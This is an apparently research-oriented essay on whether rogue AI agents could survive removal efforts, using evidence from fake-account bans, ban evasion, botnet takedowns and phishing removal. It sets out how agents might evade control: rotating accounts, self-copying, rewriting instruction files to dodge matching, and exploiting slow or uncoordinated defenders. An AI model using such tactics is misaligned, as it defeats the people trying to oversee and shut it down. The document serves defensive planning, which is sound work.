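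The two figures can move independently because Facebook removes many fake accounts soon after they are created. Meta's systems detect millions a day, often within minutes of their creation, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. This count excludes the sign-ups that Meta blocks. If a program creates a million accounts and Facebook deletes them all within minutes, the removal count rises by a million and the remaining share stays the same. The yearly totals therefore depend heavily on how many accounts people try to create. They ranged from 6.5 billion in 2019 to 2.6 billion in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026).

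When the number of fake accounts is steady, it follows a simple rule:

accounts present = accounts created per day × average lifetime in days

Facebook had about 2.1 billion daily users at the end of 2023, the last date for which it published a figure. Five per cent of that is 105 million fake accounts. Since Facebook removed about 12 million a day in late 2025, the average fake account lasted roughly nine days. But lifetimes varied widely. If 95% of the removed accounts lasted only minutes, the other 5% must have lasted about six months on average. An agent whose account passed the first checks could have plenty of time to use it.

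Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that its systems had found 99.9% of the accounts removed in the last quarter of 2025 before any user reported them. That percentage covers only removed accounts, so it doesn't show how many Meta missed.

Dormant accounts are particularly easy to miss. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes 575,000 accounts that somebody had mass-produced, mostly in Pakistan, and apparently stored for later sale to scammers. They did almost nothing, so systems that look for suspicious behaviour had little to detect. One clue that exposed them was their Hindi names. A program had combined these in ways that a Hindi speaker would be very unlikely to, a mistake that a language model would probably avoid.

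### How long spam accounts last

*Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) studied 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months. Twitter closed 77% of the spam accounts within a day of their first tweet. The 1.1 million accounts sent about 80 million tweets, an average of 73 each.

The quick suspensions changed how spammers worked. Fewer than 9% of the accounts formed relationships with ordinary users, so most spammers had to reach strangers by mentioning them in tweets or attaching spam to popular topics. But losing accounts every day did not stop the spammers. Five of the campaigns described in *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* lasted for months, using 145,000 accounts between them.

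The 77% figure probably makes Twitter look faster than it was, because the study included only accounts that Twitter eventually caught. The study also measured time from an account's first tweet, so the figure leaves out any time the account sat unused before that.

### A mass deletion and the sellers' recovery

Many spammers bought their accounts from specialised sellers. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account. Sellers filled 70% of orders within a day, usually from stock, and the median account was 31 days old when bought. Twitter's ordinary checks caught only 8% of the accounts that stayed unused.

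The researchers then looked for patterns in the accounts they had bought, such as how the sellers' programs made up names and how quickly they filled in the sign-up form. They searched a year of Twitter registrations for the same patterns and found several million matching accounts. Twitter closed an estimated 95% of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered, and made very few mistakes. Users asked for only 0.08% of the closed accounts to be reinstated, and most of those requests came from fraudsters.

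Immediately afterwards, the researchers ordered another 14,067 accounts from the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. One seller complained that all the sellers had lost their stock, and another stopped selling Twitter accounts for a time. Two weeks later the researchers bought 6,879 more, and only 54% of those were already suspended when they received them.

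Prices did not rise much, but many of the accounts sold did not work. At 4 cents an account, buyers effectively paid 40 cents for each working one just after the deletion and about 9 cents two weeks later. These figures may be too high, since some sellers replaced dead accounts for free. The sellers recovered because they could still make new accounts after the deletion destroyed their stock.

Thomas and colleagues found that obstacles at sign-up had a more lasting effect on price. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more than those without one. When Twitter required sellers to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups, 92% of their attempts failed. Phone checks, in which a new user must enter a code sent by text message, made the biggest difference. Phone-verified Facebook and Gmail accounts cost up to 150 times as much as a Twitter account without phone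 verification.

### Raids on the suppliers

Even so, phone checks are cheap to pass in many countries. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to get a fake account through a phone check on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the price of SIM cards and to rules about showing identification to buy one.

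The British price is about the same as the 10 to 15 cents per check that Thomas and colleagues saw in bulk offers in 2013. Platforms have closed tens of billions of accounts since then without making this step more expensive. But supply has limits. The Cambridge researchers found that in the month before national elections, prices rose on average by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, presumably because more people wanted fake accounts.

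Companies and police have also gone after the suppliers. In December 2023 Microsoft obtained an American court order against a group it calls Storm-1152, which had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. The group's websites sold accounts and a service for getting past CAPTCHAs. Microsoft seized the sites and named three people in Vietnam as the operators. It later reported that sign-up traffic had fallen by about 60%. The group tried to rebuild, and Microsoft went back to court in July 2024 to seize a new site.

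The 60% fall is much larger than most bans achieve, probably because so much of the supply came from one group. But the figure covers traffic soon after the seizure, and customers could have moved to other sellers later.

On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided a service that rented out numbers for passing phone verification. According to Europol, customers had used it to create more than 49 million online accounts. Police seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards, took over two websites and arrested seven people.

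It is hard to tell how much the raid achieved. Europol announced how many accounts customers had created, but not how many the platforms closed afterwards. Facebook removed more fake accounts in the quarter of the raid than in the one before, so supply did not obviously collapse, but the removal count is too erratic to rule out a smaller effect. Daily prices from the Cambridge index would be better evidence. If prices rose after 10 October and stayed high, the remaining sellers could not easily replace the lost SIM cards.

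A raid like this could also reduce how long existing accounts last. If a platform asked users to confirm their phone numbers again, anyone who had rented a number from the Latvian service would fail the check, because the police had the SIM card.

### Banned users who return

People who return after a ban often behave much as they did before. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) collected 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each made up of a banned account and a later one belonging to the same person. The later accounts tended to have similar usernames, edit the same pages and add similar text.

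The researchers trained statistical models to detect ban evasion at three points. They measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing would give 50%. The models reached 78% for predicting which banned users would return, 85% for spotting a returning user early, and 97% for matching a new account to the banned one.

Even 97% would produce many false matches on a site with millions of accounts, so moderators would still have to check each match. The study also included only people Wikipedia had caught, so it probably misses the most careful evaders. It doesn't measure how often banned users return successfully or how long their new accounts survive, the figures that matter most for estimating how long an agent could last.

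Copies of an AI agent might be easier to recognize across accounts than people are. The text files that give an API-dependent agent its instructions and memory have to reach the model in some form, so a model provider that found one agent could search other accounts for the same passages. Agents could rewrite their files to avoid this, but the new files would have to look unrelated while keeping the information the agents needed to continue.

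### Bans by AI companies

A social network sees what a user posts, but a model company can see every request an API-dependent agent makes, including its plans. The company can therefore catch an agent before it harms anyone, provided it looks closely enough and can tell the agent from a legitimate customer's.

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on the users they ban. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including influence campaigns, scams and hacking groups. But banning an account achieves very little if the user has already abandoned it. In a case from June 2025, a Russian-speaking malware developer used each account for a single conversation and then abandoned it.

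Anthropic detected a more agent-like operation in September 2025. Hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work and people making the main decisions. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. If agents copied themselves every ten days, as in the earlier example, the average copy would have time to replace itself during an investigation of that length, even if detection were instant.

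In the largest published case, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The companies allegedly generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and used the answers to train their own models.

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an agent sending one request a minute would reach in 11 hours. The traffic may have been spread very unevenly, so the average doesn't measure how much use Anthropic allows before it notices. The total is better evidence of scale. The operators kept enough accounts working to obtain millions of answers, even though Anthropic had good commercial reasons to stop them.

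Those operators had money, staff and a use for the answers that could justify a large expense. A rogue agent would have to organise its supply of accounts by itself and pay for it out of its earnings. But it would need far fewer accounts, at least at first, so it would be harder to notice.

Bans by OpenAI and Anthropic apply only to their own services, so an agent could still move to a seller of open-weight models that checks its customers less carefully.

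### What a ban costs an agent

Bans have done little to raise the price of an account. They can greatly shorten an account's life once it starts misbehaving, but spammers and scammers have maintained their scale by buying or making replacements. Replacements are affordable because a spam account needs to work for only a short time. A 4-cent account that sends 73 tweets costs its owner about a twentieth of a cent per tweet.

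Basic accounts would not cost an agent much either. A self-hosted agent that rents a processor for $1 an hour, as in Segerie's example, would spend $24 a day. Passing a new phone check every day would add 26 cents at the average American price.

The time it takes to start earning again could be a much bigger problem. A freelancer's account is valuable mainly because of its ratings and past customers, and a new one has neither. If the agent earns $26 a day and pays $24 to rent its processor, it saves $2 a day. Two weeks without work would cost it $336 in rent, which is 168 days of savings. Most spammers could survive a two-week interruption because they have no comparable bill. A new agent with no savings would have to shut down.

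A ban can also directly cost an agent money. Freelance and payment companies often hold a customer's recent earnings, and a model company may keep unused credit when it closes an account for abuse. An agent could reduce these losses by keeping small balances in several places, but it would have to open and maintain more accounts.

Getting access to the payment system in the first place may be harder still. In the 2026 threat report, Meta says AI has not automated fraud from start to finish. Meta lists setting up businesses that can accept money, and laundering that money, among the remaining bottlenecks. Scammers get people to do this work. An agent with no human helpers would need to do it alone or rely on cryptocurrency, which many customers and suppliers don't accept.

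An API-dependent agent costs less to run while it waits, because it pays for the model only when it sends a request. Its main danger is losing all its model accounts at once. Suppose each account has an independent 10% chance of being closed each day, and the agent can replace a lost account by the next day if another still works. With one account, the agent lasts ten days on average. With two, it loses both on the same day about once every 100 days, and with three, it loses all of them about once every 1,000 days.

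These figures assume that each account is closed independently. If one company can link all three accounts through a shared payment card or similar text, it can close them together, and the spares give no protection. The Twitter sellers lost most of their stock this way. They were people, so they could make more accounts the next day, but an agent that needed those accounts to think could not.

Copying themselves makes agents more vulnerable to account bans. If many copies share an account, a single ban stops all of them, and their combined traffic is easier to notice. If each copy has its own account, the agents need a steady supply of new accounts, probably from the same few sellers. One large, accurate sweep could therefore do more damage to API-dependent agents than the same number of bans spread over a year, as long as every company still serving them took part.

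## How companies and police coordinate removals

Getting every company to join a takedown is difficult because nobody has authority over the whole internet. Most participants can act only against their own customers or within their own country.

| Participant | What it can do | What it usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Registries, which run endings such as .com, and registrars, which sell names under them | Block a domain name or point it at a sinkhole | A breach of their terms, or a court order |
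| Network companies | Redirect or block traffic, and quarantine customers | A breach of their terms, or a court order |
| Sinkhole operators | Count infected machines and notify the networks they are on | Control of a name or address that the bots contact |
| Software vendors | Release patches and removal tools, and sue operators | For a suit, evidence of damage to their own business |
| Police | Seize servers and money, arrest people and, in some countries, delete malicious software | A warrant |
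| Courts | Authorise searches, seizures and the transfer of domain names | An application from police or a company |

### The Conficker Working Group

The Conficker worm gave defenders little time to organise. For most of 20 November 2008, SRI International, an American research institute, saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour probing the addresses it monitored, and nearly all of them carried older worms. By nine the next morning, it was seeing 115,000 an hour. Both figures come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study of the defenders' effort that the U.S. Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

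Conficker's bots tried to reach their author through domain names they calculated, as GameOver Zeus's bots did with their backup channel. They calculated a new list of 250 names each day, and each machine tried the list every three hours. Once researchers had reverse-engineered the code, they could calculate the lists too. The worm's encryption stopped them from sending the bots commands, but they could register all 250 names before the author did.

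Some researchers began by buying domain names one at a time. That method had already proved too expensive against the Srizbi botnet, so in late January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, which ran .biz, to block names directly. Neustar asked ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed.

Days later, the companies that run .com, .net, .org and .info joined the effort at a conference in Atlanta. A second version of the worm also used domain names with three country endings, including China's. The Chinese authorities agreed to help soon after a public holiday. According to some analysts, the authorities took over names that other people already owned, without checking them first.

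By the time the group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every name for the next ten days. It pointed the names at sinkholes and pooled the data at Georgia Tech, a university the competing companies regarded as neutral.

The author adapted within weeks, and in late February researchers found a version that would start generating 50,000 domain names a day on 1 April, under 116 different endings. Most of these endings belonged to countries, so ICANN and the group had to enlist more than 100 national registries in less than three weeks. They briefed each registry on the threat and the names to block. Some registries wanted court orders, a few said their national laws forbade the blocking, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. But the vast majority cooperated, and on 1 April they blocked every name.

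A week later the author bypassed the block with a new version that could also pass updates from machine to machine. The author used this channel to install a spam program and fake antivirus software.

The group had also failed to register some names on 10 and 17 March because of human error, which allowed more machines to fetch the new version. That version eventually reached nearly a million machines. In the early versions, each machine tried all 250 names, so a single missed name could reach every machine that was online. The later version's list of 50,000 names was much harder to block, but each machine tried only 500 of them, so one missed name would reach about 1% of machines in a day.

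Nearly all of the 15 members the Rendon Group interviewed thought their group had kept the botnet's author from controlling it. But they were judging their own work, and it is unclear how hard the author tried. No new version appeared after April 2009, possibly because the publicity scared the author off. Interviewees also conceded that a determined author would have found a gap.

They were much harsher about cleanup, which some called an "absolute failure". A year after the outbreak, at least five million computers still carried the worm, and the number fell only slowly after that. The group had not made cleanup a goal at the start, and it contacted internet providers haphazardly. Nobody identified the author, despite Microsoft's $250,000 reward. The American government contributed little, and its computer emergency team joined the mailing list only in mid-March.

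Most members of the Conficker Working Group were volunteers who worked nights and weekends, and many burned out. They recommended that future groups hire two or three people to handle the daily work. When the Rendon Group asked some members whether defenders could have handled two worms like Conficker at once, their answers differed. One thought this had already happened, and that the Zeus botnet had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

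### Microsoft's lawsuits

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, a team of lawyers, investigators and engineers, uses court orders so that it depends less on goodwill. In February 2010 it sued the unknown operators of Waledac, the spam program that Conficker had installed the year before. A federal court heard the request in secret, so the operators had no warning, and ordered the .com registry to cut off 277 domain names.

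Microsoft has used the same method many times since. It typically argues that a botnet damages its customers and misuses its trademarks or software. *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Wilde and Landi, 2024) explains that a successful suit can disable addresses, make the contents of command servers inaccessible and force internet providers to stop serving the operators. Microsoft can act without knowing who the operators are or waiting for a criminal investigation.

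In March 2020, after tracking the spam botnet Necurs for eight years, Microsoft used a court order against it. Necurs generated domain names much as Conficker had. Microsoft's engineers calculated more than six million names that the botnet would use over the next 25 months, and registries around the world blocked them.

Few companies could copy this approach. Wilde and Landi found that only the largest firms have the resources to go after criminal networks regularly, and even those firms worry about liability if they break something. American civil orders are also hard to enforce abroad.

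### A small charity in the middle

When a court hands over a botnet's domain names, someone has to run the servers they point to and notify the victims for as long as infected machines keep connecting. The Shadowserver Foundation often does this work. Krebs on Security (2020) lists its part in several major takedowns, including Rustock, GameOver Zeus and Necurs. Shadowserver wrote in 2020 that it was sending free daily reports to 107 national response teams and more than 4,600 network owners, which together covered over 90% of the internet.

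Almost all of this depended on one sponsor, the network equipment maker Cisco, which withdrew as the main funder at the end of February 2020. Shadowserver immediately lost four of the seven American staff whom sponsors had lent it, and had until 26 May to move some 1,300 servers out of Cisco's building. It needed $400,000 for the move and another $1.7 million to last the year. Its director told Krebs that many national response teams had no money and had never paid, because Cisco covered the bill.

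If the sinkholes had shut down, criminals might have been able to take over millions of infected machines again. Cisco extended the deadline to 31 August because of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Shadowserver's *Fundraising Update*. IPS News' *Shadowserver, an Internet Guardian, Finds a Lifeline* reports donations of $600,000 over three years from the security company Trend Micro, and $400,000 each from the Internet Society and Craig Newmark's philanthropy. An alliance of supporters has been Shadowserver's main source of funds since October 2022, and Shadowserver (2026) says it now sinkholes hundreds of botnets.

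Shadowserver needed $2.1 million, or about $15,000 for each of the 136 countries it served. Many governments relied on the service without paying for it, which suggests that nobody had planned for it to fail. A response to rogue AI agents would need a similar central place to collect evidence, and no government or company has an obvious duty to fund one.

### Who does what now

In recent operations, companies and police have divided the work in a fairly consistent way. Against Lumma in May 2025, Microsoft used a civil court order to take domain names, while the U.S. Department of Justice targeted the sites customers used to run the service. Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre dealt with servers in their own regions. The department seized two of the customer sites on 19 May. The operators announced three replacements on 20 May, and the department seized those on 21 May.

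In the June 2026 phase of Operation Endgame, Microsoft, Shadowserver, Proofpoint, IBM and others provided technical support, managed domains and notified victims, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Europol Operation Dismantles Malware Networks*. In November, police seized servers and 257 domain names, according to Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*.

Notifying network owners comes after the takedown and takes longer. According to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*, police announced the Qakbot takedown on 29 August 2023, and Shadowserver published its report on past infections ten days later. It later published a similar report for Rhadamanthys, so that network owners could also check the infected machines for other malware.

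### Security firms that kept data to themselves

Defenders can also slow removal by not sharing information with one another. Banks hire specialist firms to remove fake copies of their websites, which criminals use to collect passwords. The firms said they removed these sites within a few hours, but Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton found that the sites stayed up for several days on average. To explain the gap, they compared lists of fake sites from two competing firms for the last three months of 2007 (*An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense*, 2008).

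Two firms hired to remove phishing sites each knew about sites imitating the other's clients but did not pass them on. In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore said that the firm hired to remove the pages did not know about more than a third of them. Sites lasted about five days longer if that firm never found out, and two days longer if it found out late, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*.

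*Co-operating to tackle "phishing"* (Clayton and Moore, 2008) describes a company whose brand criminals were imitating on free web hosts. The 240 sites the company knew about lasted an average of 4.3 hours, while the 155 it did not know about lasted an average of 114.7 hours and accounted for 95% of the total time online. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since a site that attracts few victims is harder to find and less urgent to remove, so sharing information about sites would probably not have brought every one down to 4.3 hours.

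Eric Olson, an executive at one of the removal firms, objected that finding fake sites takes expensive staff and technology, and that the best firms would leave the business if they had to give their findings to weaker competitors. Clayton and Moore point out that antivirus companies had shared samples of malicious software since the early 1990s. They suggest a club in which every member contributes, which would answer much of Olson's objection. Moore tried to persuade the firms to share, but they refused.

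AI agents could benefit from the same lack of communication. Suppose each copy makes a new one every two days, and hosts remove copies as fast as they removed those fake sites. A copy that the right company knows about would leave 0.09 successors on average, while an unknown one would leave 2.4. If new copies landed in the two groups at random, the average would be 0.99, just below the one successor per copy needed to sustain the population. If the unknown copies' successors also stayed unknown, the population would grow.

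### Legitimate users and researchers cut off

Seizures can cut off people who did nothing wrong. In June 2014 a court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of more than 20 domain names belonging to No-IP, a company that lets people reach a home computer or camera by name even when the device's address changes. Criminals were using thousands of No-IP's names to control two spying programs. Microsoft meant to block those and let everyone else's traffic through, but its servers could not handle the load. No-IP said about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working.

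Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned No-IP's domains within days. In a settlement, it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted its abuse team, which it said would have acted at once. Companies keep takedowns secret so that operators can't escape, and this secrecy kept Microsoft from asking No-IP, the company best placed to help.

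A year earlier, Microsoft had disrupted other defenders' work. In June 2013, with help from the FBI, it seized about 4,000 domain names used by Citadel, a family of botnets that stole banking passwords. The Swiss project abuse.ch said that more than 300 of them already pointed at its sinkhole, and estimated that researchers controlled nearly 1,000. Shadowserver had been using abuse.ch's data to warn network owners about infections, and the seizure cut off that supply. Microsoft had made the same kind of mistake against Zeus in 2012.

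Either error could plausibly occur in an operation against AI agents, which would involve more companies and leave less time to compare lists. Misidentification could also be more common, because a server running a rogue agent may look exactly like one running a lawful agent. Conficker's domain names, by contrast, were random strings of letters that seldom matched a real website, although one did belong to Southwest Airlines.

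### Deleting software from other people's machines

Microsoft's Citadel sinkhole also changed settings on infected computers so that they could reach antivirus websites. Critics objected that the owners had not agreed to this. Many countries make it a crime to run a program on somebody's computer without permission, even to remove a worm. Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who came to lead the Conficker group, complained that such laws had stopped researchers from releasing the equivalent of a vaccine.

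Police have gradually gained broader legal powers to hack into computers. Until 2016, American judges could generally approve searches only within their own districts, so a warrant was of little use against a botnet spread across the country. Wilde and Landi describe how a change to Rule 41, a procedural rule, now lets one judge issue a warrant for computers anywhere in the United States. The judge can do this if criminals have used technical means to hide a machine's location, or if the victims' machines are in five or more districts. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands also expanded police hacking powers between 2016 and 2019.

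The FBI used the American power in 2021 to remove hidden programs that Chinese hackers had left on Microsoft email servers so they could get back in. Microsoft had released a patch on 2 March, but it did not remove programs already there. The FBI got its warrant on 9 April, had an outside expert check that its method would not damage the servers, removed the programs and then told the owners.

Some lawyers think this stretches the idea of a search warrant too far, and Rule 41, as a court rule, might not survive a challenge without legislation behind it. It is also unclear who would pay if a police deletion broke a hospital's server. But many small organisations lack the money and skill to clean up by themselves, and leaving malicious software in place endangers others as well as the owner. A court-approved deletion that experts have tested seems justified in such cases.

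Police cannot act in another country unless that country agrees. Formal requests for legal help can take months or years, and some states ignore them. Armed forces can act without permission, and U.S. Cyber Command reportedly disrupted a botnet abroad before the 2020 presidential election. Wilde and Landi prefer police for most such work because police answer to courts and are less likely to provoke retaliation.

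Deleting AI agents would be harder than deleting PlugX, whose copies all connected to one address. A self-hosted agent does not need to connect to any such address, so police would have to find each machine and either break into it or ask the owner for help. Police would not need a defendant to get a warrant, because a warrant authorises a search of property. A civil suit like Microsoft's is normally brought against people, even if their names are unknown, and a rogue agent may have no person controlling it.

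### Could they act within days?

Some parts of a takedown are already fast. SRI published its first analysis of Conficker's third version about two weeks after the version was discovered, and the Department of Justice seized Lumma's replacement sites in a day. Reaching agreement and getting legal authority usually take longer. The table compares four responses with how much a population of agents would grow over the same period if nobody removed any agents and there were enough machines.

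| Response | Time taken | Growth with a new copy every 10 days | Growth with a new copy every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumma: seizing the replacement sites | 1 day | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| Conficker: enlisting national registries | Up to 21 days | 8 times | Over a billion times |
| Email servers: from patch to warrant | 38 days | 45 times | Limited only by available machines |
| Conficker: from outbreak to the group's launch | 83 days | 4,000 times | Limited only by available machines |

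If agents spread at the slower rate, an emergency effort like the one in March 2009 would be fast enough to matter. At the faster rate, only the Lumma response would be fast enough, and it came at the end of a long investigation, when the court papers and contacts were already in place. At the hourly pace that Air and colleagues saw in their laboratory, agents could spread to every suitable machine within a day or two if nothing slowed them.

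Kepner and colleagues note that governments give low priority to botnets that are not engaged in serious fraud or wiretapping. But even a government that treated rogue agents as an emergency would have to find them first. Shadowserver says that it and the scanning company Censys have found thousands of copies of AI-powered attack tools on the open internet because the people who set them up left them exposed. Such a scan would miss agents that accept no incoming connections.

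Defenders would also have to use different powers. Blocking domain names stopped most Conficker machines from getting new instructions, but an agent can write its own instructions. The fastest option would be for hosting and model companies to suspend agents under their own terms of service, which takes no warrant or treaty. A few large model companies might be able to cut off agents that depend on their APIs within hours, if they agreed on how to recognise one. Agents that run on their own copy of a model might be spread across hundreds of hosting companies, some of which would act slowly or not at all.

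Conficker showed that preparation can shorten the delay. Afterwards, ICANN set up a formal process for waiving fees in an emergency and began to collect a security contact for every national registry. Hosting and model companies could prepare for rogue agents in the same way. They would need named contacts who answer at night, an agreed standard of evidence, and advance permission to share details of suspicious customers. Some members of the Conficker group worried that competition law might forbid rival companies to coordinate like this. Lawyers would probably have to settle that question before an emergency.

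The companies could then practise by letting testers run harmless, labelled programs on their servers without telling their abuse teams. The testers could report all the programs on the same day and time how long the last one took to stop. That would be a better guide to how long removing a rogue agent would take than any past takedown, because it would include the slow companies.

Even a well-rehearsed response might take three days, in which agents that copied themselves daily would multiply about twentyfold. Companies could avoid that delay only by suspending suspected agents before hearing complaints, which risks cutting off legitimate customers, as happened to No-IP's. Any agreement to act that quickly would therefore need a way to restore wrongly suspended customers within hours, and staff on hand to do it.

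## Whether botnets survive because defenders do not try hard enough

Few botnets have ever faced an effort like the one against Conficker. Someone who expects rogue AI agents to be removable could therefore argue as follows:

1. Botnets have persisted while defenders made only a weak effort to remove them.
2. Rogue AI agents would draw a strong effort.
3. A strong effort removes far more than a weak one.
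4. The survival of botnets is therefore poor evidence that rogue agents could survive.

The argument fails without the third claim, which is easy to overlook. If botnets are hard to remove for reasons that money and staff can't change, a bigger effort against AI agents would meet the same obstacles.

### What defenders have spent on botnets

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) estimated how much the world spent each year dealing with botnets and the other infrastructure behind online crime.

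| Type of spending | Worldwide cost per year, 2010–2012 |
|---|---|
| Users cleaning up infected machines | $10 billion |
| Companies' general defences | $10 billion |
| Antivirus software | $3.4 billion |
| Software companies' patches | $1 billion |
| Policing | $400 million |
| Cleanup by internet providers | $40 million |

Policing comes to about 1.6% of the total. Anderson and colleagues didn't add up the figures themselves, because several are right only to an order of magnitude. But the contrast with ordinary crime is large. They cite an estimate that Canada's criminal justice system cost $13 billion in 2003, while Canadians spent $10 billion on protecting themselves. They also found that police investigated few botnets in depth, and they listed only seven takedowns in two years. They concluded that countries should spend less on antivirus software and much more on catching criminals.

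In 2019, a follow-up study by much of the same team, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, repeated the advice and called the world "particularly bad" at prosecuting people who run criminal infrastructure. In a talk on the findings, *Plus Ça Change*, Clayton (2019) listed police budgets among the things that had stayed the same since 2012, and said that criminals did not expect to be caught and were "mainly correct". *To Catch a Hacker*, a report from the American think tank Third Way, puts the arrest rate for computer crimes in the United States below 1%. By comparison, American police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes in 2016.

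Known botnets also ran for years before anyone acted against them. Microsoft tracked Necurs for eight years before going to court, and Sality lasted even longer. The claim that defenders have mostly made a weak effort against botnets is therefore well supported.

Weak effort is only part of the explanation, because botnets are also cheap to rebuild. Anderson and colleagues report that criminals who infect computers for customers charged $130 per thousand machines in the United States and as little as $3 in China. At those prices, an operator could replace a botnet of 20,000 machines for between $60 and $2,600. Defenders therefore have good reason to pursue the operator instead of the machines, which is the kind of effort they neglect most. That effort would help least against rogue AI agents, because they have no operator.

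Spending does not always lead to removal either. Germany's national cleanup centre notified about 315,000 owners of infected computers in its first year, at a cost of about €2 million, or roughly €6 per owner. But Conficker declined no faster in countries with such centres than elsewhere. Police have also become more assertive in recent years, according to Wilde and Landi's paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Yet ransomware payments reached a record of more than $1 billion in 2023, though they might have been higher without the police.

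### Why phishing pages disappeared faster than child abuse images

Comparing how quickly different kinds of criminal website are removed tests more directly whether effort matters. Moore and Clayton (2008) made this comparison in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, using data from 2007 and early 2008.

| Type of website | Sites | Mean time online | Median time online | Who sought removal |
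|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, on hacked machines | 105 | 3.5 hours | Under an hour | The impersonated company |
| Phishing, on free web hosts | 240 | 4.3 hours | Under an hour | The impersonated company |
| Fake escrow services | 696 | 222 hours | 25 hours | Volunteers |
| Recruitment of money launderers | 67 | 308 hours | 188 hours | Mostly volunteers |
| Child sexual abuse images | 2,585 | 719 hours | 288 hours | Hotlines and police |
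| Illegal pharmacies | 82 | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours | Apparently nobody |

The phishing figures leave out the much longer-lived pages that the impersonated company did not know about.

Defenders' motivation seems to explain more of these differences than attackers' technique does. The pharmacies and some phishing sites not in the table all hid behind a changing set of hacked machines. Those phishing sites lasted 96 hours on average, a fourteenth as long as the pharmacies, because banks pursued them.

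The recruitment sites, which advertised for people to pass on stolen money, provide a similar comparison. One set of seven sites used the name of a real investment company. All seven disappeared at the same time, after an average of 40 hours, probably because the company had complained. The same design then reappeared under the name of a company that did not exist, and those sites lasted 214 hours. Banks also lost money through such recruitment, but none of them pursued the sites, because removing them might have benefited a competitor instead. Rogue agents that did a little harm to many companies could escape attention for the same reason.

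Child abuse images are an exception to this pattern. Nearly every country prohibits them, yet sites hosting them stayed up for an average of 30 days, more than 150 times as long as ordinary phishing pages.

Moore and Clayton attribute the delay to how reports were routed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, contacted British hosting companies directly and expected them to remove the images within 48 hours. When a site was abroad, the foundation informed that country's police, and perhaps a local hotline, but took no further action. The national police had to pass the report to a local force, which might collect evidence before contacting the host. Police also cared more about catching offenders than about removing pages quickly. The foundation said that contacting foreign hosts itself would be "treading on other people's toes". Firms that removed phishing pages did not share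 this concern and wrote to hosts anywhere in the world.

Later evidence supports this explanation. Even the Dutch hosting company that ignored most complaints forwarded nearly half of the child abuse reports it received to the customer, almost immediately.

Police also have less practice at takedowns than private firms do. Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson (2016), in *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*, interviewed 24 people who worked on removing criminal websites. The interviewees had removed about 1.3 million sites in total, and the British police officers among them accounted for 0.23% of these. The percentage is rough because organisations count takedowns differently, but the gap is very large. Officers said that getting help from police abroad could take three months, so they only asked for it in serious cases.

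Governments that regarded rogue AI agents as a grave threat might slow their removal in the same way. They could give the job to police or intelligence agencies, who might ask hosting companies to leave the agents running while investigators gathered evidence. Making removal a high priority speeds it up only if somebody quickly tells the company that can switch off the server.

### Islamic State supporters on Twitter

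Twitter's campaign against Islamic State shows how much one company can do when it tries hard and can act worldwide on its own authority. Twitter reported suspending 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism between August 2015 and December 2017.

For *Disrupting Daesh*, Maura Conway and colleagues followed 722 accounts that supported Islamic State in early 2017 and 451 that supported other jihadist groups, such as the Taliban. Twitter suspended more than 25% of the Islamic State accounts within five days of their creation, but fewer than 1% of the others. After 70 days it had suspended about 65% of the Islamic State accounts and under 20% of the others.

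The true gap may be wider, because Twitter removed some Islamic State accounts before the researchers could record them. But the other accounts were a convenience sample, and Islamic State supporters may also have been easier to recognise. Many posted links to official propaganda, and those who did lost their accounts soonest.

The suspensions broke up a community of Islamic State supporters. The median account had 177 followers in 2014 and 14 in 2017, and many supporters moved to Telegram. Some of the decline probably had other causes, since Islamic State was also losing territory and the United States and its allies were campaigning against its messages. Klapper's *Islamic State's Twitter traffic drops amid U.S. efforts* reports the Obama administration's figure of a 45% fall in the group's Twitter traffic over two years.

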